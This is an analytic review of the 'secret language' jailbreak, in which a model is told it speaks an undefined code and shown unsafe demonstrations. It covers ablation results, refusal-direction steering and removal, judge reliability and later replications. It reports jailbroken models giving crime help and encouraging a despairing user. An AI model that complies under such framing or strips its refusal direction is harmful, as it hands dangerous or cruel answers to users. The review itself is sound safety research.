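# Whether models invoke a latent unsafe persona when told they speak a secret language

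## What do refusal, persona and obfuscation mean in a language model?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text is likely to come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Their developers train them to refuse certain requests, such as for help with a crime, and other people look for wordings that get past the refusal. In one of the stranger attempts, in 2023, researchers told GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, that it communicated in a secret code, and gave it a few examples of unsafe answers. GPT-4 then gave unsafe answers of its own, although the whole exchange was in ordinary language. One possible explanation is that the model switched from its usual helpful character to a worse one. Whether that is right depends on what "character" can mean for a program, and on what researchers can measure.

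### How a model learns to refuse

Anthropic, the company behind Claude, describes its training as two steps, pre-training and post-training. In pre-training, the model processes a huge body of text in short chunks called tokens (a common word, part of a longer one, a punctuation mark) and learns to predict which token probably comes next. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) points out that to continue a worked multiplication, the model needs some procedure for multiplying. To continue a story in which Linda asks David for a job reference while David secretly wants the same job, it needs some representation of what each of them wants. It needs the same kind of representation to continue speeches and forum quarrels, so it learns to produce many characters, including nasty ones, because the text contains them.

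A base model, which has only been through pre-training, has no fixed character, but it can already pass for a crude assistant. Marks and colleagues describe a 2021 set-up in which researchers put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's question. The examples alone made a helpful answer the likely continuation, without any change to the model. Jailbreaks often contain examples too.

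Developers teach a language model to act as an assistant during post-training. They give it dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and adjust its internal numbers so that helpful, accurate answers become more likely and harmful ones less likely. As a result, the finished chat model mostly does what the user asks, but refuses when the request is harmful. Improvements in general capability also increasingly come from post-training, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

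### Characters a model can play

Researchers use "persona" to mean a character, with its traits and ways of speaking, that a model can enact. The default is the Assistant persona, which is helpful and harmless. Marks and colleagues compare the model to an author and the Assistant to a character in the author's story. They think it dubious to attribute beliefs and goals to the network, but sensible to discuss the beliefs and goals of a character in the text it generates, just as readers discuss what Hamlet wants. The term describes a pattern in the output, where certain opinions, manners and choices appear together, as they do in people. It doesn't imply that a model experiences anything when it plays a character.

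A persona shift is a change in which character the model enacts. It can show in behaviour or in the model's internals, and one unsafe answer is weak evidence for it. A model that gives one dangerous answer and then goes back to recommending sunscreen has certainly failed to refuse. To say that it changed character, one would want to see its tone, its self-description or its answers to unrelated questions move as well. (The persona selection model proper, the thesis that post-training picks out one character whose traits then largely determine the assistant's behaviour, is a bigger claim, and Marks and colleagues are themselves unsure how complete it is.)

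### Framing and obfuscation

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a jailbreak as a prompting attack "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs". For counting successes, the result matters more than the intent. Defined by its result, a jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request it learned to refuse in safety training.

A framing attack changes the setting around a dangerous request, while obfuscation changes how the request itself is written. To frame a harmless question, such as how to poach an egg, a user could ask for a scene in which a ship's cook teaches a recruit to do it. Anyone could still read the request. To obfuscate the question, the user could send it in Morse code without the scene, and nobody could read it without decoding it. Recasting a request as computer code also counts as obfuscation.

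Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Text*, give framing attacks a formal shape. They treat a prompt as a goal plus a framing, an idea they take from psychology, where "90% survival" and "10% mortality" state the same fact and leave different impressions. The goal fixes what speaks for and against complying, on several counts, and the framing fixes how heavily each count weighs. The model complies when the weighted total passes a threshold:

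$$\omega(F)\cdot(r_T - b_T) > U$$

Here $r_T$ holds the rewards of carrying out task $T$, $b_T$ the penalties, $\omega(F)$ the weights that come with framing $F$, and $U$ the threshold. Suppose a request scores +4 for usefulness and −6 for danger, and the threshold is zero. With equal weights of 1, the total is −2 and the model refuses. If a story halves the weight on danger, the total becomes 4 − 3 = +1 and the model complies with the same request. This is a postulate about how framing could work, which nobody has measured in a real network. It also doesn't settle whether a persona is involved, because a prompt might halve the weight on danger by putting the model into a reckless character or just by making the danger look fictional.

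Jailbreak taxonomies mostly separate role play from obfuscation. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) sort attacks into seven families, with role play and fictional scenarios in one and encoding and obfuscation in another. NIST lists role play and encoding under separate headings. *LLM Alignment--Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2026) makes the same distinction, on the grounds that fictional wrappers stay within natural language whereas obfuscation alters the surface of the text. The categories can overlap, however. Giarrusso and colleagues classify semantic rewording as obfuscation, though anyone can read a reworded request, and they labelled their 1,364 attack dialogues for combinations of techniques because attackers mix them. The secret-language prompt is also awkward to classify. It mentions a code but doesn't use one,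 so it is a framing attack with obfuscation as its theme.

### Directions inside a model

A model that has taken on a new persona and a model that did not recognize a request as dangerous can produce the same sentence, so researchers also look at the numbers inside the model. A model turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers that each add something to it. The vector at a given layer is called an activation. Because the layers also draw on earlier tokens, the activation at the end of a prompt can carry information about the whole prompt. Researchers usually read it there, just before the answer begins.

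The usual way to find a property in these numbers is a subtraction. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations of each group at one layer and one token position, and took the difference of the means:

$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

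Real activations have thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. If two harmful requests give activations (5, 5) and (3, 7), and two harmless ones give (2, 1) and (0, 3), the averages are (4, 6) and (1, 2). Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives the direction r = (3, 4).

Steering means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs. Adding (3, 4) to the harmless request at (2, 1) moves it to (5, 5), where one of the harmful requests sat. Arditi and colleagues used steering to make a model refuse a question about the benefits of yoga.

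Removing a direction works by projection. Scale r to length 1, which gives r̂ = (0.6, 0.8), measure how far the activation extends along it, and subtract that part:

$$x' = x - (x\cdot\hat r)\,\hat r$$

For (5, 5) the extent is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. Subtracting 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 5.6) leaves (0.8, −0.6). For the harmless (2, 1) the extent is 2, and the subtraction again leaves (0.8, −0.6). The model can no longer use this direction to tell the two requests apart.

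Projection can damage a model's output because it moves activations to where ordinary ones don't lie. In the toy example, the harmless activations sat at 2 and 2.4 along r, but projection moves every activation to zero. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, warn that nothing guarantees the new vector is meaningful in the model's space, and they saw one model produce nonsense. Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Centered Ablation*, removed a refusal direction at the last layer of Google's Gemma-2-9B and got degenerate, repetitive text on half of the prompts. After they corrected the direction for what ordinary activations have in common, the figure fell to 1%.

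Before any intervention, r shows only a correlation. Harmful and harmless requests differ in vocabulary and subject as well as in harm, and the subtraction picks up all of these differences. Adding or removing r tests whether it affects the model's behaviour. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* that adding a direction tests whether it is sufficient to produce a behaviour, while removing it gives evidence on whether the behaviour needs it. Correlation alone can be misleading. Among the directions that Dang and Ngo tried, the one that best separated harmful from harmless requests was the worst one to remove.

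Interventions need controls as well, because any large enough disturbance to a network will change its behaviour. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) also removed unrelated directions (sentiment, formality and a random one) to see whether removing any direction would have the same effect. It varied the strength of the intervention on one model, Qwen3-8B. Most refusals survived at a low strength and none at a middle one, and at the highest the text itself began to degrade. Wang and colleagues found that several distinct directions controlled safety refusals about equally well, so a direction that works may not be the only one. It is also not necessarily the direction that a given jailbreak changes. To show that it is, researchers have to measure the direction while the jailbreak is in the prompt.

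### Scoring an unsafe answer

The unsafety rate is the share of all responses that a judge labels unsafe. Many papers instead report an attack success rate, which often counts a request as broken if any of several tries succeeds, so the result depends heavily on the number of tries. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate that an attack with a 1% chance of succeeding on each independent try has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 tries.

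The judge used to be a list of phrases. As Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, recounts, early studies called an attack successful if the response did not open with a stock refusal. Others used toxicity classifiers, and more recent work relies on language models as judges, some of them with a rubric. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, had shown why phrase lists mislead: plenty of jailbroken responses neither refuse nor contain anything useful. Their own score is

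$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A refusal scores zero, and so does rambling that is neither specific nor convincing. Against 1,361 responses with human labels, phrase matching overshot the human scores by 0.484 on average, nearly half the scale, and the rubric by 0.012. Automated judges still make mistakes. The best of the six that Mu compared with human labels passed 5.8% of failed attacks as successes on one dataset.

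The choice of judge can determine whether framing or obfuscation appears more effective. Nguyen and colleagues tested both kinds of attack on three small open models, translating requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic or wrapping them in a science-fiction story. Translation succeeded on 96.0% of requests when measured by phrase matching, but on only 2.7% when measured by a rubric judge. When the researchers read the final responses from one of the models, they found that 31 of 50 had only translated the request back into English. The story had a success rate of 37.3% by the rubric judge, but 0% by a trained classifier, compared with 62.7% for translation by the same classifier.

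Incoherent text is hard to judge for harmfulness, and this is a particular problem after steering. Dang and Ngo gave the same 120 collapsed outputs to two standard judges. The HarmBench classifier labelled 1.7% of them harmful and Llama-Guard labelled 98.3%, though the two agreed on fluent text. Depending on the judge, a broken model can therefore look like a nearly perfect defence or a nearly perfect attack. To avoid this, Wang and colleagues count an intervention as successful only if the answer also stays coherent. Jailbreaks that work through the prompt alone can damage answers too, but the damage is smaller in more capable models. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, found that 28 jailbreaks reduced the benchmark performance of Claude Haiku 4.5 by a third on average, and that of the much stronger Opus 4.6, at its highest thinking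 setting, by 7.7%.

### One unsafe answer, several possible causes

A good judge can establish that an answer is unsafe, but not why the model gave it. *LLM Alignment--Utility Asymmetry* distinguishes "refusal failure", in which the model recognises a request as harmful but does not refuse, from "semantic evasion", in which the request never triggers the safety behaviour. Refusal failure looks like the better guess for a framing attack, because the request stays in plain view, but that term doesn't explain why the model didn't refuse. The model may have answered because it was enacting a character who would answer, because the prompt resembled nothing in its safety training, or because it was continuing a pattern set by the examples in the prompt. The unsafe text could be identical in every case, so the text alone may not show whether the model changed character or something else failed.

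## What happens when a model is told that it speaks a secret language?

The secret-language prompt came out of research on real ciphers. In *GPT-4 Is Too Smart to Be Safe*, Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023) tested whether safety training, which is mostly in ordinary language, still held when someone wrote to a model in Morse code or a substitution cipher. Often it did not. They then tried the secret-language prompt, and GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to about seven in ten of their English questions about crime. They also ran the prompt with parts removed or replaced, which gives some idea of what the effect depends on. They mainly tested the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, however, and a 2026 model may not react the same way.

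### What the models received

Yuan and colleagues called their general set-up CipherChat. Each prompt began by telling the model that it was an expert in a particular cipher and asking it to communicate in that cipher. The prompt then explained the cipher and gave three demonstrations, each an enciphered question with an unsafe answer, before asking the real question, also enciphered. A simple program decoded the model's reply. In early trials the models tended to translate the question instead of answering it, so the researchers added an instruction not to translate.

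The secret-language prompt has the same structure but no cipher. The role statement refers to a code that nobody has defined, and the prompt gives a further instruction to use the code instead of explaining it. The demonstrations, the question and the answer are all in plain English or plain Chinese. The researchers named the prompt SelfCipher because they suspected that the model might have a private cipher. As evidence, they listed a few strings of jumbled letters, digits or punctuation that GPT-4 exchanged with them under the prompt. Without the prompt, it replied with a stock refusal. It's unclear whether these strings mean anything, since a model can produce text that looks like a cipher without encoding anything in it. In the main experiment, GPT-4 answered in readable prose.

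The questions came from a Chinese safety benchmark. Yuan and colleagues chose 11 domains, including crimes, privacy, insults and mental health, removed questions tied to China, and sampled 199 from each domain, or 2,189 in all. They made the English version with Google Translate and corrected it by hand. Human annotators wrote the answers in the demonstrations. Every question in a domain came with the same three demonstrations, all from that domain, so a question about crime always followed three unsafe answers about crime. The researchers don't report trying unsafe demonstrations from one domain on harmful questions from another, which would have helped to show whether GPT-4 needed examples close to the question or just general examples of bad behaviour.

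GPT-4 also judged whether the answers were unsafe, using a separate instruction for each domain. Garbled or irrelevant answers still counted toward the total. In the Crimes domain, the researchers compared the judge with human annotators on 50 answers per setting. Its accuracy averaged 96.3%, and was 97.9% for GPT-4's English answers under the secret-language prompt. That is good enough for an effect of this size, but the researchers validated the judge only in this domain.

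### Neither half of the prompt works alone

The most detailed results are for the Crimes domain. In English, GPT-4's unsafety rates were:

| | No demonstrations | Unsafe demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| **No role statement** | 0% | 1.0% |
| **Role statement** | 3.0% | 70.9% |

Each cell rests on 199 questions, so 1.0% means two unsafe answers, 3.0% means six and 70.9% means 141. If the effects of the two parts simply added up, the complete prompt would produce about 4%. The interaction is what remains after subtracting the separate effects:

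$$70.9 - 3.0 - 1.0 + 0 = 66.9 \text{ percentage points}$$

Nearly all of the effect therefore comes from combining the role statement with the three unsafe answers. The same answers had almost no effect without the role statement, so GPT-4 was not just copying the examples in its prompt. Mentioning a code alone did not disable its safety training either.

The role statement and the demonstrations could both be necessary even if they do the same job. Suppose that refusal has a threshold, as Farzam and colleagues assume in their formula for framing, and that a request starts 5 points below it. If the role statement adds 3 points and the demonstrations add 3, either one alone leaves the request 2 points short and the model refuses. Together they put it 1 point over, and the model complies. The percentages would then show a large interaction even though both parts work in the same way. The table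 is therefore evidence against any account in which one part is enough, but it doesn't show why GPT-4 needed both.

The same pattern appears in Chinese and in GPT-3.5, but it is weaker. All figures are percentages, and the last column shows the interaction, calculated as above.

| Crimes domain | Neither | Demonstrations only | Role statement only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Chinese | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 53.3 | 48.3 |
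| GPT-3.5, English | 0 | 3.5 | 12.6 | 38.2 | 22.1 |
| GPT-3.5, Chinese | 0 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 35.7 | 23.7 |

GPT-3.5 gave unsafe answers more often than GPT-4 when given either part of the prompt alone, but less often when given both. Yuan and colleagues attribute GPT-4's higher rate under their prompts to its better grasp of instructions, an explanation reflected in their paper's title.

### Changing the examples and changing the name

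In one control, the researchers kept the role statement but replaced the unsafe demonstrations with harmless ones they wrote by hand. GPT-4's unsafety rate in English fell from 70.9% to 1.0%. The rate with no demonstrations was 3.0%, but the difference between 1.0% and 3.0% is only four answers out of 199 and may mean nothing. A code and a few worked examples are therefore not enough to produce the high unsafety rate unless the examples are unsafe.

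The other control changed only the name of the language. GPT-4 received the same instructions and unsafe demonstrations, but the role statement named English instead of a code. The rate again fell to 1.0%. The extra length of the prompt, the claim to expertise and the instruction not to translate all stayed in place, so they can't explain the higher rate with the code. In the Chinese test, naming Chinese lowered the rate from 53.3% to 9.6%. That was still 19 answers out of 199, compared with one without the role statement. Some of the Chinese effect apparently came from the rest of the statement.

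In preliminary trials, Yuan and colleagues varied the language named in the role statement. GPT-4 gave an unsafe answer when the statement named a cipher, a made-up word or a fake language, and refused when it named human language. The paper shows this for a single question and gives no rates, so the evidence is little more than anecdotal. If the pattern held up, the word "cipher" would not be essential, and any language that GPT-4 took to be unusual might have the same effect.

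Yuan and colleagues did not run a more informative test, which would combine the unsafe demonstrations with a role unrelated to language, such as a beekeeper or a pirate. If a model playing a beekeeper gave as many unsafe answers as one playing a speaker of a secret code, the cause would be the move out of its usual role rather than the code. If it refused, the unfamiliar language would look more important. The renamed prompts don't separate these possibilities, because naming English removes the strange language and also gives the model a role very close to its normal one.

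### Comparison with real ciphers

Yuan and colleagues took the real ciphers apart in the same way, and with GPT-4 in English these behaved differently from the secret-language prompt. These are again unsafety rates in the Crimes domain, in percent:

| Prompt | Complete | Without role statement | With safe demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret language | 70.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Morse code | 55.3 | 60.8 | 39.7 |
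| Caesar cipher | 73.4 | 52.8 | 25.6 |
| ASCII codes | 68.3 | 57.8 | 2.0 |

The Caesar cipher replaces letters with other letters, and ASCII represents characters as numbers. The secret-language prompt was ineffective without the role statement, but removing the statement made little difference for the Caesar cipher, ASCII or Morse code. The rate for Morse code was slightly higher without it.

With real ciphers, the enciphered demonstrations already show the model that the conversation is in code, so a role statement saying so may add little. With the secret-language prompt, the model can learn this only from the role statement. Role could therefore still play a part in real ciphers, and the table fits two explanations. One is that real ciphers work through concealment and the secret language works through role play. The other is that both depend on the model treating the conversation as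 coded, but differ in how it learns this.

In the last column, where GPT-4 saw harmless examples, it still gave unsafe answers to 39.7% of the questions in Morse code and 25.6% of those in the Caesar cipher. Encoding the request seems to have had an effect of its own in these two cases, unlike merely mentioning a code. But in ASCII the rate dropped to 2.0%, about as low as with the secret-language prompt.

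The contrast also does not hold in Chinese. When the researchers encoded Chinese questions in UTF, another standard for representing characters as numbers, GPT-4 was unsafe 46.2% of the time with the role statement and 2.5% without it. GPT-4 behaved similarly with the secret-language prompt, although UTF really does disguise the text. With the same encoding, removing the role statement barely changed GPT-3.5's rate, which went from 39.2% to 36.7%. The finding that real ciphers don't need the role statement is therefore true of GPT-4 with three encodings in English, but it can't safely be generalized to all obfuscation.

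Ciphers are also harder for the model to use. In samples of 50 answers, human annotators judged 86% of GPT-4's English answers in Morse and 94% of those in the Caesar cipher to be natural and relevant, but none of GPT-3.5's answers in either cipher were. The secret-language prompt requires no decoding, and the rates were higher, as expected, at 96% for GPT-4 and 100% for GPT-3.5. A cipher that the researchers made by randomly scrambling the alphabet failed even with more than ten demonstrations. The models could apparently use only the character-level ciphers that appeared in their pre-training data.

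*GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe*, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024, says in its abstract that its secret-language prompt outperformed human ciphers "in almost all cases". The prompt contains no actual cipher. In the Crimes domain, it came first in two of the four combinations of model and language. The Caesar cipher narrowly beat it with GPT-4 in English, and UTF beat it with GPT-3.5 in Chinese.

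### Cruelty without a harmful request

Yuan and colleagues found the highest rates of unsafe answers in domains where the user often doesn't ask for anything dangerous. In mental health, insults and unfairness, almost every answer was unsafe in both languages. The rates were lower for privacy, inherently unsafe topics, and questions about how to avoid some harm.

A typical message in the mental-health domain comes from someone who has lost hope and finds life meaningless. GPT-4 normally expressed sympathy and pointed to professional help, but under the secret-language prompt it agreed with the despair. "Jailbreak" is an awkward word for this failure, because the message doesn't ask for anything forbidden and the problem is how the model responds.

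The published examples show the change in tone well. Someone asks whether long use of a phone will harm their eyesight. In English GPT-4 confirmed that it would and mocked the user; in Chinese it called the worry groundless and recommended carrying on. Someone else complains that a program has no search function and insults its programmers. In English GPT-4 joined in, speaking as one of the worthless programmers, whereas in Chinese it turned on the user. The nastiness is common to all four answers, but the opinions are not. If this is a character, it has a recognisable manner and no settled views, at least across languages. (The researchers picked these examples, so they may be more colourful than the average.)

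This could be a persona shift, but the demonstrations could again explain the result. Each domain had its own unsafe examples, which the researchers included partly to make the model respond from a negative or toxic perspective. GPT-4 might have become cruel because it was enacting a cruel character, or because it was continuing three samples of cruelty. Comparing the domains is also risky because the judge used different criteria. In mental health it assessed whether an answer could harm the user's mental health, while in Crimes it looked for harmful or toxic content. The researchers checked only the second kind of judgment against human readers.

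Yuan and colleagues tested the models on 100 general instructions from Alpaca, a collection of everyday tasks, using the secret-language prompt from the Crimes domain. GPT-4 completed 99 successfully and GPT-3.5 completed 98. With a real Caesar cipher, GPT-4 completed 84. So the prompt's three unsafe answers about crime and its fictional code did not make GPT-4 useless or uncooperative on harmless requests.

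A thoroughly malicious character might have sabotaged some of these tasks, and GPT-4 evidently did not. But the graders assessed only whether the answers were natural, relevant and correct, so a sneering answer with the right content would have passed. GPT-4's one failure came when it was asked whether a remark about an easy test was positive, negative or neutral. It answered that in the code the sentence meant that someone had completed a mission without difficulty. That answer, at least, fitted the story of a secret language. One answer in a hundred is weak evidence, but a count of unsafe answers would miss this kind of behaviour.

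### Other models of the time

Yuan and colleagues also tried the English prompt on six other models, with 50 questions about crime for each. The spread was enormous:

| Model | Natural and relevant answers | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Chat 180B | 98% | 70% |
| Llama 2 Chat 13B | 98% | 24% |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 80% | 16% |
| Claude 2 | 100% | 6% |
| text-davinci-003 | 100% | 2% |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 100% | 0% |

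The numbers with a B give a model's size in billions of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts. Text-davinci-003 was an earlier OpenAI model. With 50 questions, each answer counts for two percentage points, and a score of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. The zero for the largest Llama 2 is also hard to interpret because the researchers reached the model through a public demonstration page run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts models, and they suspected that the page had added its own safety prompt.

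The effect was not universal in 2023. Claude 2 and text-davinci-003 gave sensible answers under the prompt and hardly ever unsafe ones, and they had no trouble reading it, since it was in plain English. GPT-4's vulnerability therefore came from something about that model and its training, not simply from being a language model.

### Later attempts to repeat it

A year later, Yuan and several of the same colleagues used the secret-language prompt again in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024), as one of six attacks for testing a new kind of safety training. They took 200 harmful questions from two public collections and judged the answers by hand. GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to 6.5% of the questions, and ChatGPT to 81.0%. In the original experiment, GPT-4 had been the worse of the two OpenAI models by a wide margin. The questions and the judge were different this time, and the model versions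 may have been too, so the reversal can't be attributed to a single cause. But it suggests that GPT-4's original 70.9% was specific to the model version and questions tested.

In a later, independent study, *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) drew 200 questions from the same two collections and used Llama-Guard-3 as the judge. Both groups trained some base models to refuse in the standard way and compared these with finished models that Meta had released.

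| Model | Who did the safety training | Unsafe answers | Re-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | Meta | 0% | 2024 |
| Llama 3 70B | Researchers | 51.5% | 2024 |
| Mistral 8x7B | Researchers | 90.5% | 2024 |
| Llama 3 8B | Meta | 0% | 2025 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Researchers | 58.0% | 2025 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Researchers | 94.5% | 2025 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Researchers | 87.5% | 2025 |
| Mistral 7B | Researchers | 91.5% | 2025 |
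| Qwen2 7B | Researchers | 92.0% | 2025 |

The secret-language prompt works on models from several developers, provided that their safety training is basic. Without the prompt, the five models that Wang, Qin and colleagues trained to refuse gave unsafe answers to between 1.5% and 8.5% of the same kind of questions. The prompt didn't work at all on Meta's own versions. When given the prompt, their version of Llama 3 70B gave unsafe answers 51.5% of the time, compared with 0% for Meta's. Both versions have the same base model, so the difference must come from what was done after pre-training.

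More training of the basic kind did not protect models against the secret-language prompt. Wang, Qin and colleagues raised the number of refusal examples from 800 to 5,000 and added many more helpful ones. Gemma 2's rate of unsafe answers to plain harmful requests fell from 30.5% to 8.5%, but its rate under the secret-language prompt rose from 56.0% to 87.5%. Three of the other four models also got worse under that prompt, and Llama 3.1 70B stayed above 94%.

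They also sampled many answers to each question and counted an attack as successful only if every answer was unsafe. With 64 tries, the success rate for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 58.0% to 16.5%. With 128 tries, the rate for the 70B version fell from 94.5% to 35.0%. So for most questions, the models could still give a safe answer with the prompt in place, even if their most likely answer was unsafe. The prompt therefore doesn't seem to switch the model entirely into another mode, though the larger model gave no safe answer in 128 tries for about a third of the questions.

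Two other kinds of training did stop the attack almost completely. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* observes that refusals nearly always come at the very start of an answer. Across 800 attack prompts, Meta's smaller Llama 3 model refused 478 times within the first five tokens and twice later on. The researchers trained models to break off and refuse at any point in a harmful answer, and the attack's success rate fell from 51.5% to 0% for Llama 3 70B and from 90.5% to 0.5% for Mistral 8x7B. Wang, Qin and colleagues trained models to reason about the safety of a request before answering, which lowered the rate to 0% for both sizes of Llama 3.1 and to 3.5% or less for the other three models. Both groups built their safety training from ordinary harmful instructions, with no lessons about codes, so a model can learn to resist this secret language without seeing any in safety training.

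Both re-runs confirm that the complete prompt can produce unsafe answers at high rates, but neither group repeated the test with the role statement or the demonstrations alone. The evidence for an interaction between the two still comes only from tests of two OpenAI models from June 2023.

Nobody appears to have published a replication on a model released in 2025 or 2026. The closest is *aiXamine*, a large evaluation by Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), which includes a test based on the work of Yuan and colleagues. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 99.9 out of 100 for safety on it, GPT-5 mini 96.8 and the older GPT-4o 64.9, but these scores pool four kinds of encryption, with no separate figure for the secret-language prompt. *Safety Paradox*, by Hoang, Le and colleagues (2026), lists results for recent models under the name SelfCipher, from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 77.7% for DeepSeek V3.2,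 but this was a different attack because the requests were enciphered with a Caesar cipher. The 28 jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues tried on Claude models include three real encodings from the original paper but not the secret language. Given how Meta's 2024 models did, today's leading models would probably resist the unmodified 2023 prompt, but that is a guess.

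## What explanations have been offered, and what does each predict?

GPT-4 gave many unsafe answers when it received both the role statement and the unsafe demonstrations, but hardly any with only one. At least five explanations might account for this. GPT-4 might have a cipher of its own. The prompt might fall outside what its safety training covered. Its training to follow instructions might have outweighed its training to refuse. It might have copied the examples, or it might have taken on a different character. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls gaps in safety training and conflicting goals a prominent hypothesis about jailbreaks in general, but adds that nobody yet understands well enough why safeguards fail.

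### A cipher inside the model

Yuan and colleagues drew their own hypothesis from research on much smaller language models. In *Investigating the Existence of "Secret Language" in Language Models*, Wang, Shi and Zhang (2023) built an automatic search for absurd inputs that a model treats as meaningful. They called what they found in five models a hidden vocabulary.

Yuan and colleagues guessed that GPT-4 had developed a private code from the ciphers in its pre-training data, and that the role statement would activate it. GPT-4 would then implicitly encipher the question and decipher its answer, even though all the visible text stayed in English. Safety training in ordinary language would not apply to the enciphered version. They compared the role statement to the instruction to think step by step, a short phrase that brings out an ability the model already has.

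Wang, Shi and Zhang's original finding concerned gibberish that models treat as meaningful. The secret-language prompt is very different, because GPT-4 would have to turn a readable question into something else. Yuan and colleagues could only infer a cipher from GPT-4's behaviour, because outside researchers can't inspect its activations.

### Gaps in safety training

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two ways that safety training fails, one of which is mismatched generalisation. Pre-training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can learn to follow instructions in a format where it has not been taught to refuse.

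Their main example was Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. They tested it on 32 harmful requests taken from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety tests. GPT-4 complied with 3% of the plain requests, and with 34% when both the request and the answer were in Base64. GPT-3.5 complied with only 3% of the encoded requests, but it couldn't understand most of them, so the low rate is little evidence that it was safer. GPT-4 could read Base64 but apparently hadn't learned to refuse harmful requests written in it.

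Mismatched generalisation could apply to the secret-language prompt even though that prompt hides nothing. Wei and colleagues use the term for disguised text, but also for prompts that put the harmful request among several random ones, where anyone could still read it. Those prompts worked on 44% of the requests with GPT-4 and 47% with Claude v1.3, an early Anthropic model. On this view, a prompt is more likely to work the less it resembles, as a whole, the examples in safety training. A conversation that is supposedly in code, with an assistant that cheerfully explains crimes, probably resembles none of them. Yuan and colleagues also suggested this as a reason why telling a model to use a non-natural language might be enough to get past its safety training.

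Mismatched generalisation can also explain why GPT-4 needed both parts of the prompt. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests compound attacks, which combine techniques that a model resists separately. Its hypothesis is that these attacks can succeed because the combination lies further from what safety training covered. In a small-scale example of the same pattern, encoding only the request in Base64 worked 9% of the time and encoding only the answer worked 6% of the time, while encoding both worked 34% of the time.

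Any jailbreak that works can be described as "outside safety training" unless there is an independent measure of how far the prompt is from the training data. Developers rarely publish that data, so this distance is hard to measure.

### Instructions against refusal

Wei and colleagues called the other failure competing objectives. Developers train a chat model to predict text, to follow instructions and to be safe, and a prompt can set these aims against each other. The conflict is already there in training. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of GPT-4, OpenAI maximised a sum that looked roughly like this:

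$$R - \beta D + \gamma P$$

Here $R$ is a score for how much human raters would like the answer, $D$ measures how far the model has moved from its earlier version, and $P$ measures how well it still predicts ordinary text. The weights $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the balance. A refusal can raise $R$, but the other two terms keep the model close to what it learned before. Suppose that refusing gains 2 points on $R$ but loses 3 on the other terms because it is such an unnatural continuation. The total is then higher if the model answers. Training teaches the model a compromise between the terms, though the finished model doesn't calculate the sum as it writes, and an attacker can look for prompts where that compromise leads it to answer when it should refuse.

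One such attack asks the model to open its answer with an enthusiastic sentence. GPT-4 follows this instruction because it looks harmless, and after an enthusiastic opening a refusal would be a very odd continuation. The attack worked on 22% of the 32 requests. When Wei and colleagues replaced the enthusiastic opening with a plain greeting, the figure dropped to 6%. Another attack, which set rules against the usual wording of a refusal, worked on 25%, and reversing the rules brought this down to zero. (With 32 requests, 22% is seven and 6% is two, so only the general pattern deserves much trust.)

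Wei and colleagues also put role play in this category. Popular role-play jailbreaks of the time contained dense instructions for playing a character, and some told the model to start its answer with the character's name. On their account, the character could be little more than a set of instructions that conflict with refusing.

The secret-language prompt could work the same way. The role statement gives GPT-4 a task, and the demonstrations show how to do it. Since no demonstration contains a refusal, refusing would mean doing the task badly.

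### Copying the examples

Imitation is the simplest explanation. Given a few questions with answers and then a new question, a language model tends to answer as the examples did. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) calls this the ability to "carry on in the same vein". If imitation is the cause, a model shown three unsafe answers to questions about crime should tend to answer the next such question unsafely too.

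Copying alone can't explain the result, because GPT-4 did not copy the same three answers when the prompt left out the role statement. But the role statement might make GPT-4 copy them. The prompt never defines the secret code, so the demonstrations are the only clue to what speaking it involves. GPT-4 might therefore follow three bad answers that it would not normally follow.

### A change of character

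The idea that a model might change character is older than the secret-language experiment. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argued that a model can infer what a text's author probably believes and wants, and then continue the text as that author would.

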